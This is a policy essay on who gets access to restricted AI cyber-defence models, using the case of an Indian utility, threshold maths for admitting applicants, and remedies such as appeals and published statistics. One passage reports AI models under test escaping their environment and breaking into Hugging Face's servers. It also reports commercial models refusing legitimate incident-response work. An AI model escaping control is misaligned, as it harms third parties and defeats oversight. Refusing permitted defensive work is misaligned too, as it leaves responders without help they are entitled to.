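Suppose a state-owned electricity company in India serves 40 million people. It has six security staff, a contractor that watches its network at night, and billing software that a local firm wrote fifteen years ago. It applies for Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest tier, because running a grid does not by itself justify a higher one.

| Requirement | The company's position | Likely difficulty |
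|---|---|---|
| Account in a supported country | Has a company mailbox and an administrator | Low |
| Identity documents | Has a registration number; an employee must show a physical ID | Low |
| Professional credentials | Needs none for this tier | None |
| Phishing-resistant login from December 15 | Must buy hardware keys through public procurement | Moderate |
| Data storage | Anthropic stores members' data by default | High if local rules keep grid data in the country |
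| Payment | Has a yearly budget in rupees | High |

Anthropic's identity check rejects digital licences and photocopies. Many Indians carry official documents on their phones, so the employee may have to fetch the original card.

**Credentials** matter if the company later wants Red Team Access to attack its own systems. Infrastructure operators have to submit a listing in a sector registry, and some smaller countries may not have such a registry. An outside testing firm could have more trouble, because two of the three kinds of testing accreditation on Anthropic's list come from British and American government schemes, which a respected firm in Nairobi has little reason to join. A recent CVE credit is a fairer route because it is free and does not depend on where the firm works.

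Exams are less fair. A $2,000 certification course and exam would cost a tester who earns $800 a month two and a half months' pay, but would cost one who earns $8,000 a month about a week's pay.

Data rules can block an application that meets every other requirement. Pradhan's *The Making of a Mythos* (2026), a brief for an Indian defence research institute, points out that India's push to keep data at home is hard to reconcile with letting a foreign AI system audit the national payments network. According to Tech Observer, India's central bank is likely to enforce its data localisation rules strictly when banks adopt AI models. Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears* suggests an outright ban, but Gupta's July account of Indian policy does not mention one.

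Using a local cloud account may not solve this. Amazon made Claude available in Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and other countries through "cross-Region inference", according to The AI Report's *Amazon Bedrock Expands Cross-Region Access to Anthropic Claude Models*. With this method, a data centre in another country can process a request from a customer in Jakarta. The electricity company would also need an exemption from Anthropic's data storage to get approved access on Amazon Bedrock. Google's program would exclude the night contractor, since only internal security teams may use the restricted model.

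Before it applies, the company should ask its regulator which data may leave the country. It might get permission to scan the billing program's code but not customer records or maps of the grid.

AI scans are priced in dollars. Pradhan reports that the scan that found an OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost $20,000. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so a defender would need to budget for the full $20,000. That would pay an engineer earning $800 a month for more than two years, or one earning $8,000 a month for two and a half months. If the rupee lost 20 percent of its value against the dollar, the same scan would cost 25 percent more in rupees.

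Even with approval and a budget, the company still has to repair the flaws the model finds. Pradhan attributes weak protection of Indian power grids largely to a lack of resources, and cites a report that more than 270 substations lacked modern firewalls. Finding more flaws in those substations would be of limited use until somebody paid for the equipment.

The case for access is strongest for the locally written billing software, because no foreign vendor will search it for flaws or send a patch. But it is also hard to repair. Pradhan describes a similar problem at Indian banks, which have built layers of their own software around slow-changing central systems, so flaws tend to be more complex and take longer to fix.

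Suppose a serious flaw in the billing software has a 90 percent chance of going unfound without access and a 30 percent chance of being patched once found. For a flaw in popular office software, the chances might be 10 and 90 percent. Access would then lead to a fix in 27 percent of cases for the billing software, against 9 percent for the office software. An operator that judged the two only by how quickly their owners patch would wrongly favor the office software.

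### What officials, researchers and developers say

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, accepted the need to seek access through Glasswing but told a conference that "we cannot wait for that process". Gupta reports that the ministry was testing critical code with other models and encouraging departments to spend at least 15 percent of their IT budgets on security.

Others in India wanted clearer rules. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that "India should not settle for discretionary access". He proposed that India be treated as an ally or, failing that, be covered by a transparent framework for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the company AI&Beyond, argued that case-by-case approval could turn access into a bargaining tool between governments, and preferred published tiers.

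Pradhan objects to a private company controlling access without a law, a treaty or anyone to hold it accountable. She wants countries in India's position to work together to push for open international norms on testing AI systems, and to learn to verify developers' claims for themselves.

Allied status would help India but leave out most of the Global South. Published requirements would help both India and a Kenyan utility, and Anthropic has now published them for its two lower tiers. These requirements do not protect either country from another sudden suspension. In June, Krishnan was concerned about stable access, and the OECD entry describes fears that a cut-off could paralyse public utilities and financial systems.

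The developers have promised wider reach without saying where or when. Anthropic said in June that it intended to expand "much further" geographically, but it named no countries and gave no date. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) promoted a plan for "democratizing AI-powered defense". In April, OpenAI had said its program should reflect the breadth of people and organisations that do defensive work. Flynn put Google's total cybersecurity funding at more than $100 million worldwide, although the 35 clinics he described serve American institutions.

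Commitments like these would be easier to judge if each developer published how many national incident response teams it aims to admit by the end of 2027 and its approval rate for applicants from each region.

### Patches, warnings and help from vendors

Defenders without access to AI cyber capabilities can still install the patches that large vendors develop with them. But the WannaCry attack hit many Indian organisations two months after Microsoft had released a patch. Pradhan notes that the affected systems were running outdated software or had never received the patch.

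National authorities have mainly provided advice. India's central bank sent advisories on AI-accelerated attacks to banks and payment operators, according to KPMG (2026). In May, CERT-In (2026) published a 38-page blueprint telling organisations to check continuously for exposed systems instead of relying on periodic audits. Such advice is free and can reach thousands of organisations, but a company with six security staff may already know what to do and lack the people to do it.

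CERT-In has gone beyond advice by arranging tests of Aadhaar, the national identity system, and of government login systems. A national team with its own access could arrange similar tests for other essential services.

In August, Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, told Thai readers in *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) that they could access the model through partners' security tools, and advised them to review how they audit their code. ThaiCERT did not mention there having any access of its own.

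Buying such a tool may suit the electricity company better than applying for access itself. In June, OpenAI started a similar scheme that lets approved security vendors build a version of GPT-5.5 that refuses fewer requests into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The vendor goes through OpenAI's checks, and the company gets a service it may already know how to use. The company still needs a vendor that sells in its country and will examine fifteen-year-old billing software.

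Pradhan suggests that Infosys and TCS could pass on findings from Glasswing members they already work with, such as Microsoft and Google. The two Indian companies know Indian systems and employ people who can fix them, but she warns that the foreign companies may hold back valuable knowledge. For Finacle, which is Infosys's own product, giving Infosys direct access would be simpler.

### Open-weight models

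Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Nobody has to pass an identity check, and the developer can't switch off a copy that is already running in Mumbai or Nairobi. Confidential code can also stay in the country. Gupta reports that Indian companies were considering two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen, partly because they could cost less to run and users can adapt them.

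Krishnan estimated that the alternative models his ministry used were about 60 to 70 percent as capable as Mythos. He did not explain how the ministry measured this, so the estimate does not show that they would find 60 to 70 percent of the flaws Mythos finds. Pradhan is optimistic about cheaper models because two security companies, Vidoc and AISLE, came close to reproducing Mythos findings with public models. But the models she names, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are American and run on their developers' terms, so those results are weaker evidence of what defenders could do with models they can download.

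Google's Flynn warned that smaller open-weight models might struggle to repair complex flaws and might require teams to build their own tools. Google sells a competing product, but the point about tools is reasonable because the electricity company's six staff would have to set up the model, give it safe access to the code and sort its mistakes from real findings.

They would also need suitable chips. Just Security reports that Indian firms are severely short of computing power and that US export approvals that once took weeks were taking months. A country that avoids American control over a model can therefore still need American permission to get the hardware, unless it rents computing power or buys chips elsewhere. Bindra also warned that Washington might read widespread use of Chinese models as a political signal.

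A weaker model can still provide good protection if attackers are using something similar. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws, of which an open-weight model can find 60 and Mythos can find those and 30 more. If a defender runs the open-weight model first and patches everything it finds, a criminal with the same model will find nothing left to exploit. An attacker with a model as good as Mythos could still find the other 30. Open-weight models therefore help most against ordinary criminals and least against states with stronger tools.

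This protection depends on Chinese laboratories continuing to publish good models, and DeepSeek, one of the best known, may withhold its strongest. If laboratories did this, existing copies would keep working, but defenders who had chosen open-weight models to avoid asking an American company for permission would have to ask a Chinese one or keep using a model that fell further behind each month. Criminals who rely on free downloads would also lose access to newer models, but a hacking group with contacts inside a laboratory, or a government that can demand access, might still get them.

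The electricity company can prepare for either supplier to cut it off. It could keep its test cases and records of past flaws in a form that works with any model, so that changing models takes days instead of months. It could also run an open-weight model on its most confidential code and use Defense Access for the rest. Gupta's sources expected companies that left American models to be slow to return, because switching requires new performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. If the developers take another year to widen access, some of the defenders they hoped to admit may no longer want to apply.

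## Setting the bar and correcting wrongful exclusion

A state electricity company in India, a pseudonymous maintainer and an eight-month-old testing firm may all be honest but look doubtful to a reviewer who has never heard of them. Whether to admit them depends on how likely they are to be honest and what the program would gain or lose by admitting them.

### How sure a program should be

Let B be the benefit from admitting a legitimate user, H the harm from admitting someone who misuses the access, and p the probability that an applicant is legitimate. Saying yes brings B with probability p and H with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

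**admit when p > H / (B + H)**

If misuse would do 50 times as much harm as legitimate use would do good, an operator should grant access only when it is at least 50/51, or about 98 percent, sure that the applicant is legitimate. It should then refuse an applicant it is 95 percent sure of, although 19 out of 20 such applicants are legitimate. With a bar this high, most applicants who narrowly miss it will be legitimate defenders, even if every reviewer applies the rule perfectly.

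H should include only the harm that approval would add. Someone Anthropic rejects can use another model, and if that model would let them do 80 percent of the damage, H falls from 50B to 10B and the bar falls to 91 percent. But an honest applicant may be able to use the other model too, which reduces B. The table shows some invented cases, with the original benefit set to 1.

| Situation | B | H | Bar |
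|---|---|---|---|
| No other model available | 1 | 50 | 98% |
| Another model gives attackers 80% of the harm and defenders nothing | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| It gives attackers 80% of the harm and defenders 40% of the benefit | 0.6 | 10 | 94% |
| It gives both sides 80% | 0.2 | 10 | 98% |
| No other model, but the applicant is under attack and gains ten times as much | 10 | 50 | 83% |

The availability of other models therefore justifies a lower bar only if those models help attackers more than defenders, which they probably do. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's threat research group, points out that attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse them or strip the safety training out of one. Most security teams don't have the expertise to run such a model at short notice. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) adds that American defenders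 have to go through procurement, compliance and audits before they can use a tool. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to military commands and has a commercial interest in the access rules the article proposes.

The substitutes are also weaker. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites a US government test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that two Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. H is therefore close to its full value when a model is new, so the bar should start high and come down over the following months.

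The last row of the table describes an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's responders had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse, but the commercial models they tried refused to help because the work involved submitting attack commands and exploit code. The responders instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The case shows how much a refusal can matter during a particular incident, but *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that it doesn't establish that commercial models generally fail incident responders.

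Even a two-day review would be too slow for a team in that position. A program could phone a contact it already has, or the national response team, and then give the organisation under attack 72 hours of access to read logs and analyse malware. Criminals could stage an emergency, but they would gain little from permission to analyse malware. None of the three developers has published a standing route like this. OpenAI came close after attacks on US water systems this summer, when it offered the affected states and utilities Daybreak access, technical help and up to $1 million in credits.

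### How a neutral credential excludes unequally

As an example with invented figures, suppose 1,000 legitimate defenders apply to a program, 500 from large organisations and 500 from small ones. The program asks everyone for the same security certificate, which 90 percent of applicants from large organisations and 40 percent of those from small ones have. It then also accepts another form of proof, such as a recent client report with the confidential parts removed. Among applicants without the certificate, 60 percent of those from large organisations and 70 percent of those from small ones can provide this other proof.

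| | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Have the certificate | 450 | 200 |
| False rejections with the certificate alone | 50 (10%) | 300 (60%) |
| Can provide the alternative proof | 30 | 210 |
| False rejections with either proof accepted | 20 (4%) | 90 (18%) |

Accepting only the certificate wrongly excludes six times as many small applicants as large ones, although size is not part of the rule. Accepting the alternative as well cuts total false rejections from 350 to 110. Small applicants' share of those rejections falls only from 86 to 82 percent, so a program that reported only this share would hide most of the improvement.

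The alternative proof admits 240 more legitimate defenders. If one misuser does as much harm as 50 defenders do good, accepting the proof is worthwhile if it admits at most four extra misusers. An operator could estimate the number of extra misusers by accepting the alternative for three months, checking a random sample of the reports with the clients named in them, and counting the fakes.

A missing certificate is also stronger evidence of misuse for a large applicant than for a small one. Suppose a reviewer starts out 99 percent sure that each applicant is honest, and only 10 percent of misusers can produce the certificate. Nearly every honest large organisation has one, so the reviewer's confidence in a large applicant without it should drop to about 92 percent. Most honest small applicants don't have one, so confidence in a small applicant without it should drop only to 98.5 percent,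 which still clears the 98 percent bar. Requiring the certificate from every applicant would reject 300 small defenders who meet the operator's own threshold.

That result depends on how confident the reviewer is at the start. Misusers may prefer to pose as small firms, because a one-person company is easier to invent than a bank. If the reviewer started out only 97 percent sure of small applicants, a missing certificate would lower that figure to below 96 percent, and the reviewer would reject the applicant. Only the program's own records of past applicants can show which starting figure is closer to the truth, and no developer has published such records.

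### The dispute over broad and narrow access

OpenAI has argued since April for admitting as many legitimate defenders as it can verify, because it thinks risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a move from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. The best evidence for OpenAI's approach is its scale. Pogorelec's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reported that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September. Glasswing had about 200 members in June.

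OpenAI can also point to its code-checking tool, Codex Security, which by April had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for critical and high-severity flaws. But that tool used less permissive models than the ones in dispute, so its record is better evidence for widely distributing ordinary defensive tools than exploit-writing ones.

Broad access also makes a developer's claims easier to check. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a program open to many organisations creates more opportunities for reproducible reports across different kinds of project. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to its partners, outside researchers could test only public models.

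Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group in April because it had no safeguards that could reliably stop misuse. The strongest support for that choice is how far ahead the model was at the time. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that Mozilla used it to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed in a single version of Firefox, while earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive bugs. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the model may not explain the whole twelvefold difference. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found that Mythos could chain several lesser bugs together and write code to test whether they were exploitable, abilities that criminals with the same model could have used against anyone's software.

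The Firefox result supports starting with a few vendors, but it is much weaker support for keeping the group small for long, because Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of defenders would probably need such tools. Those outside the group had no way to improve their position. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) states that no African organisation was inside the Mythos program and that no policy adopted in Addis Ababa, Nairobi or Pretoria could change that. Outsiders can't confirm the first claim because Anthropic kept most members' names private, but the second was clearly right while Anthropic chose the members.

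The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) goes further than OpenAI in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Saxe wants developers to make strong cyber capabilities widely available in the models they host, while monitoring for abuse and responding quickly. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation without AI, so Saxe expects them to gain less from it. Saxe's best evidence is that AI tools for deceiving people had been available for several years without transforming crime. By July, reports from developers and Britain's NCSC had mostly found AI improving existing methods of attack.

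Saxe also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on hosted models, where a dedicated team can watch and block them. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 is a counterexample, although Anthropic caught it. Whether defenders will benefit more than attackers also depends on how fast they fix the flaws they find. By November, maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

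Many security professionals share Saxe's dislike of restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the US government's June controls. It had nearly 150 signatures within four days of the directive, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). But the letter opposed a sudden government cut-off, so someone could sign it and still want developers to vet the users of their strongest models.

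The three positions differ mostly in their estimates of H, the added harm. Saxe considers it low because attackers have other tools, while Anthropic considered it high in April because nothing else matched Mythos. Both could be right about different models. Freely available models can already do much of what is needed to read malware or check whether a known flaw is real, so a program offering access for those tasks should admit nearly everyone it can identify. If a new model writes better exploits than anything an attacker can download, it is reasonable to limit access to a small group for the first few months.

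*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommended a similar approach before any of these programs existed. It advised developers to promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny the most dangerous ones by default to all but a few defenders. It also warned that denying a capability to every defender creates an "offensive overhang", which leaves organisations more vulnerable to adversaries who have a similar capability. For the most dangerous models, it proposed that a tightly controlled operator, possibly a government, test other organisations' systems for them, so that a hospital, for example, could learn its weaknesses without qualifying for access.

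### What could correct a wrongful refusal

The table shows which remedies the three developers offered in December 2026.

| Remedy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Detailed for the two lower tiers | Detailed for individuals, general for organisations | General |
| Equivalent proofs | Yes, for Red Team Access | None published | None published |
| Sponsorship by a trusted body | No formal route | Pilot with a public-sector security body | No formal route |
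| Reserved places | No | No, but credits for organisations with small budgets | No |
| Reasons for refusal | Not promised | Support staff cannot give details | Not promised |
| Independent appeal | None published | None published | None published |
| End date for exclusivity | None | None | None |

**Publishing criteria** takes a developer little work beyond keeping a web page accurate. OpenAI does one part of this particularly well: its eligibility page shows individuals which plan or login requirements they still have to meet before they start the identity check. Applicants can game a published list by obtaining its easiest item, such as credit for finding a trivial flaw, so the developer should watch for any item that new applicants suddenly start to favour and make it harder to meet.

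**Equivalent proofs** would do the most for small firms, as the example of the 1,000 applicants suggests. Reviewers would spend more time on them, because they can look up a certificate in a registry but have to read a client report. If each report took two hours at $75 an hour, admitting the extra 240 defenders would cost $36,000, or $150 each. A friendly client could write a false reference, but this would be riskier if reviewers phoned a random tenth of the clients, using numbers from a public source rather than the application.

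**Sponsorship** lets an organization vouch for an applicant it already knows. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat information with thousands of US utilities, public hospitals, schools and police forces. The pilot gives an initial group Daybreak access, training and hands-on help. OpenAI has not announced the group's size or whether MS-ISAC's endorsement replaces any of the usual checks.

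Vouching for applicants takes staff time, and a sponsor may favour its paying members or sell endorsements. A developer could suspend a sponsor whose applicants misuse the access, but a harsh penalty would make sponsors vouch only for well-known applicants. Judging a sponsor on its applicants' rate of misuse over several years would be fairer than judging it on a single case. Applicants also need more than one possible sponsor, or a single sponsor could block their access.

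**Reserved places** would stop large applicants from taking all of a program's capacity. OpenAI has instead reserved $1 billion in credits for essential services, nonprofits and open-source projects. It began in the United States and planned to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks. Its form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, warns that an expression of interest doesn't guarantee eligibility, funding, model access or a particular timeline, so a water company that the scheme is meant to help could still receive nothing.

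An operator should reserve some of its reviewers' time for small organisations but hold every applicant to the same standard. If it can review 100 applications a week, it could set aside 40 slots for organisations with fewer than 250 employees and give unused slots to the general queue. Large applicants would wait somewhat longer, but nobody would be admitted who would otherwise fail. A bank could try to claim a reserved slot through a small subsidiary, so the operator should count the employees of the whole corporate group.

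**Giving reasons for refusal** would help an honest applicant fix a mistake. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company said that Anthropic had verified them instantly, but OpenAI kept returning the same ambiguous message that other users had reported. A colleague on the same team got through after trying several devices. The researcher suspected that the cause was an earlier application made by mistake through the route for organisations, but OpenAI's support staff couldn't confirm or rule that out.

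Google promises a reply only to eligible partners, so an organisation that fails can't tell silence from delay.

Detailed reasons for a rejection could help a criminal prepare a better application, but a short list of codes would reveal much less. "Document unreadable", "name does not match", "evidence of work too weak", "unsupported location" and "ownership" would cover most honest mistakes. "Security concern" could cover cases where an explanation would reveal how the program detects impostors. The operator should report how often it uses this code, because reviewers could otherwise use it for every decision that is awkward to explain.

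**An independent appeal** would let someone other than the original reviewer review the case. OpenAI's support staff told applicants in *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem* that they could neither retry nor appeal a denied verification. OpenAI's current help page permits another attempt if the verification process offers one. Anthropic lets applicants reapply after a week, which helps when the problem was a blurry photograph but not when the reviewer misread a firm's good evidence.

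Appeals would cost little compared with the subsidies these companies provide. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants each year, and 200 appeal. At three hours a case and $100 an hour, the appeals would cost $60,000 a year. An appeals panel could include experienced incident responders who work for neither the developer nor its competitors. For Anthropic's highest tier, some members would need security clearances, because the US government takes part in the review and the government's reasons may be secret.

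Impostors might appeal repeatedly to learn what the panel looks for, so each decision should allow only one appeal. A bigger weakness is that large organisations with lawyers will appeal more often than volunteers, so the panel should also review a random sample of uncontested refusals. If it reversed 30 percent of refusals for small firms and 5 percent for large ones, the operator would know that its reviewers or criteria were at fault.

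**An end date for exclusivity** would limit how long early members keep their advantage. After that date, anyone who met the published criteria could have the same model, with the same safeguards against misuse. Anthropic opened Mythos to applications six months after Glasswing began, but it had never committed to a date. Google has promised to expand partner access to Fairwind but hasn't set a date.

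Restrictions can outlast the reasons for them. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, compares the June directive to US encryption controls in the 1990s. Under those controls, the products companies could use at home differed from those they could sell abroad, until the Clinton administration loosened many of the rules late in the decade.

A fixed date could arrive before the safeguards are ready. The developer should be able to extend it, but only by publishing the reason and a new date. A better trigger might be an outside test showing that a freely downloadable model is as capable as the restricted one, because restricting access then does little to stop attackers. With Chinese models four to seven months behind, that could happen within half a year. A developer could most easily game either rule by releasing a slightly better restricted model just before the date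 and restarting the wait. The date should therefore apply to a level of ability, measured on a fixed set of tests, whatever the model is called.

### Figures a program should publish

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of the costs and benefits of releasing AI systems openly, lists records that researchers would need to judge a restricted release, including who received access, how long protective fixes took to reach users, and how often models refused defensive work. Without these records, outsiders can't distinguish a real head start from "privileged access that never became protection".

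Approval rates and average waiting times can mislead. A developer could raise its approval rate by discouraging weak applicants from applying, or shorten its average wait by rejecting difficult cases quickly. Publishing the number of unfinished applications and the slowest tenth of waiting times would expose both practices. Totals also depend on what is counted. OpenAI's figure of 2,000 combines organisations and workspaces, and one company may have several workspaces. Where only two or three organisations from a country apply, the developer should report them by region so that nobody can identify a rejected applicant.

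Bianco advises security teams to track how often models refuse their requests. Approved members could share those counts with the developer to help it measure the refusals that continue after approval. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* argues for also measuring help given to attackers, since a developer could reach zero false refusals by refusing nothing.

| Figure to publish | Breakdown | Public in December 2026? |
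|---|---|---|
| Applications received, approved, refused and unfinished | Tier, size, sector, country | No |
| Current members | Tier, size, sector, country | Totals only: more than 650 for Google; 2,000 organisations and workspaces for OpenAI in September; about 200 for Glasswing in June |
| Actual waiting time, both typical and slowest tenth | Tier, size, sector, country | No; Anthropic publishes targets and warns of Red Team delays |
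| Refusals by reason code | Size, sector, country | No |
| Reapplications, appeals and reversed decisions | Size, sector, country | No |
| Access withdrawn, including by mistake | Tier and cause | No; OpenAI has acknowledged one error without giving the number of accounts |
| Confirmed misuse by approved users | Tier and type of proof accepted | No |
| Legitimate requests blocked after approval | Tier and type of work | Partly; OpenAI has reported internal test results for one cyber model |
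| Flaws found, reported and patched | Sector and severity | Partly; Anthropic publishes a dashboard for open-source software |
| Share of affected users who have installed the patch | Size, sector, country | No |
| Time between the first member's access and open applications | Model | Not reported as a figure, but launch dates allow an estimate |
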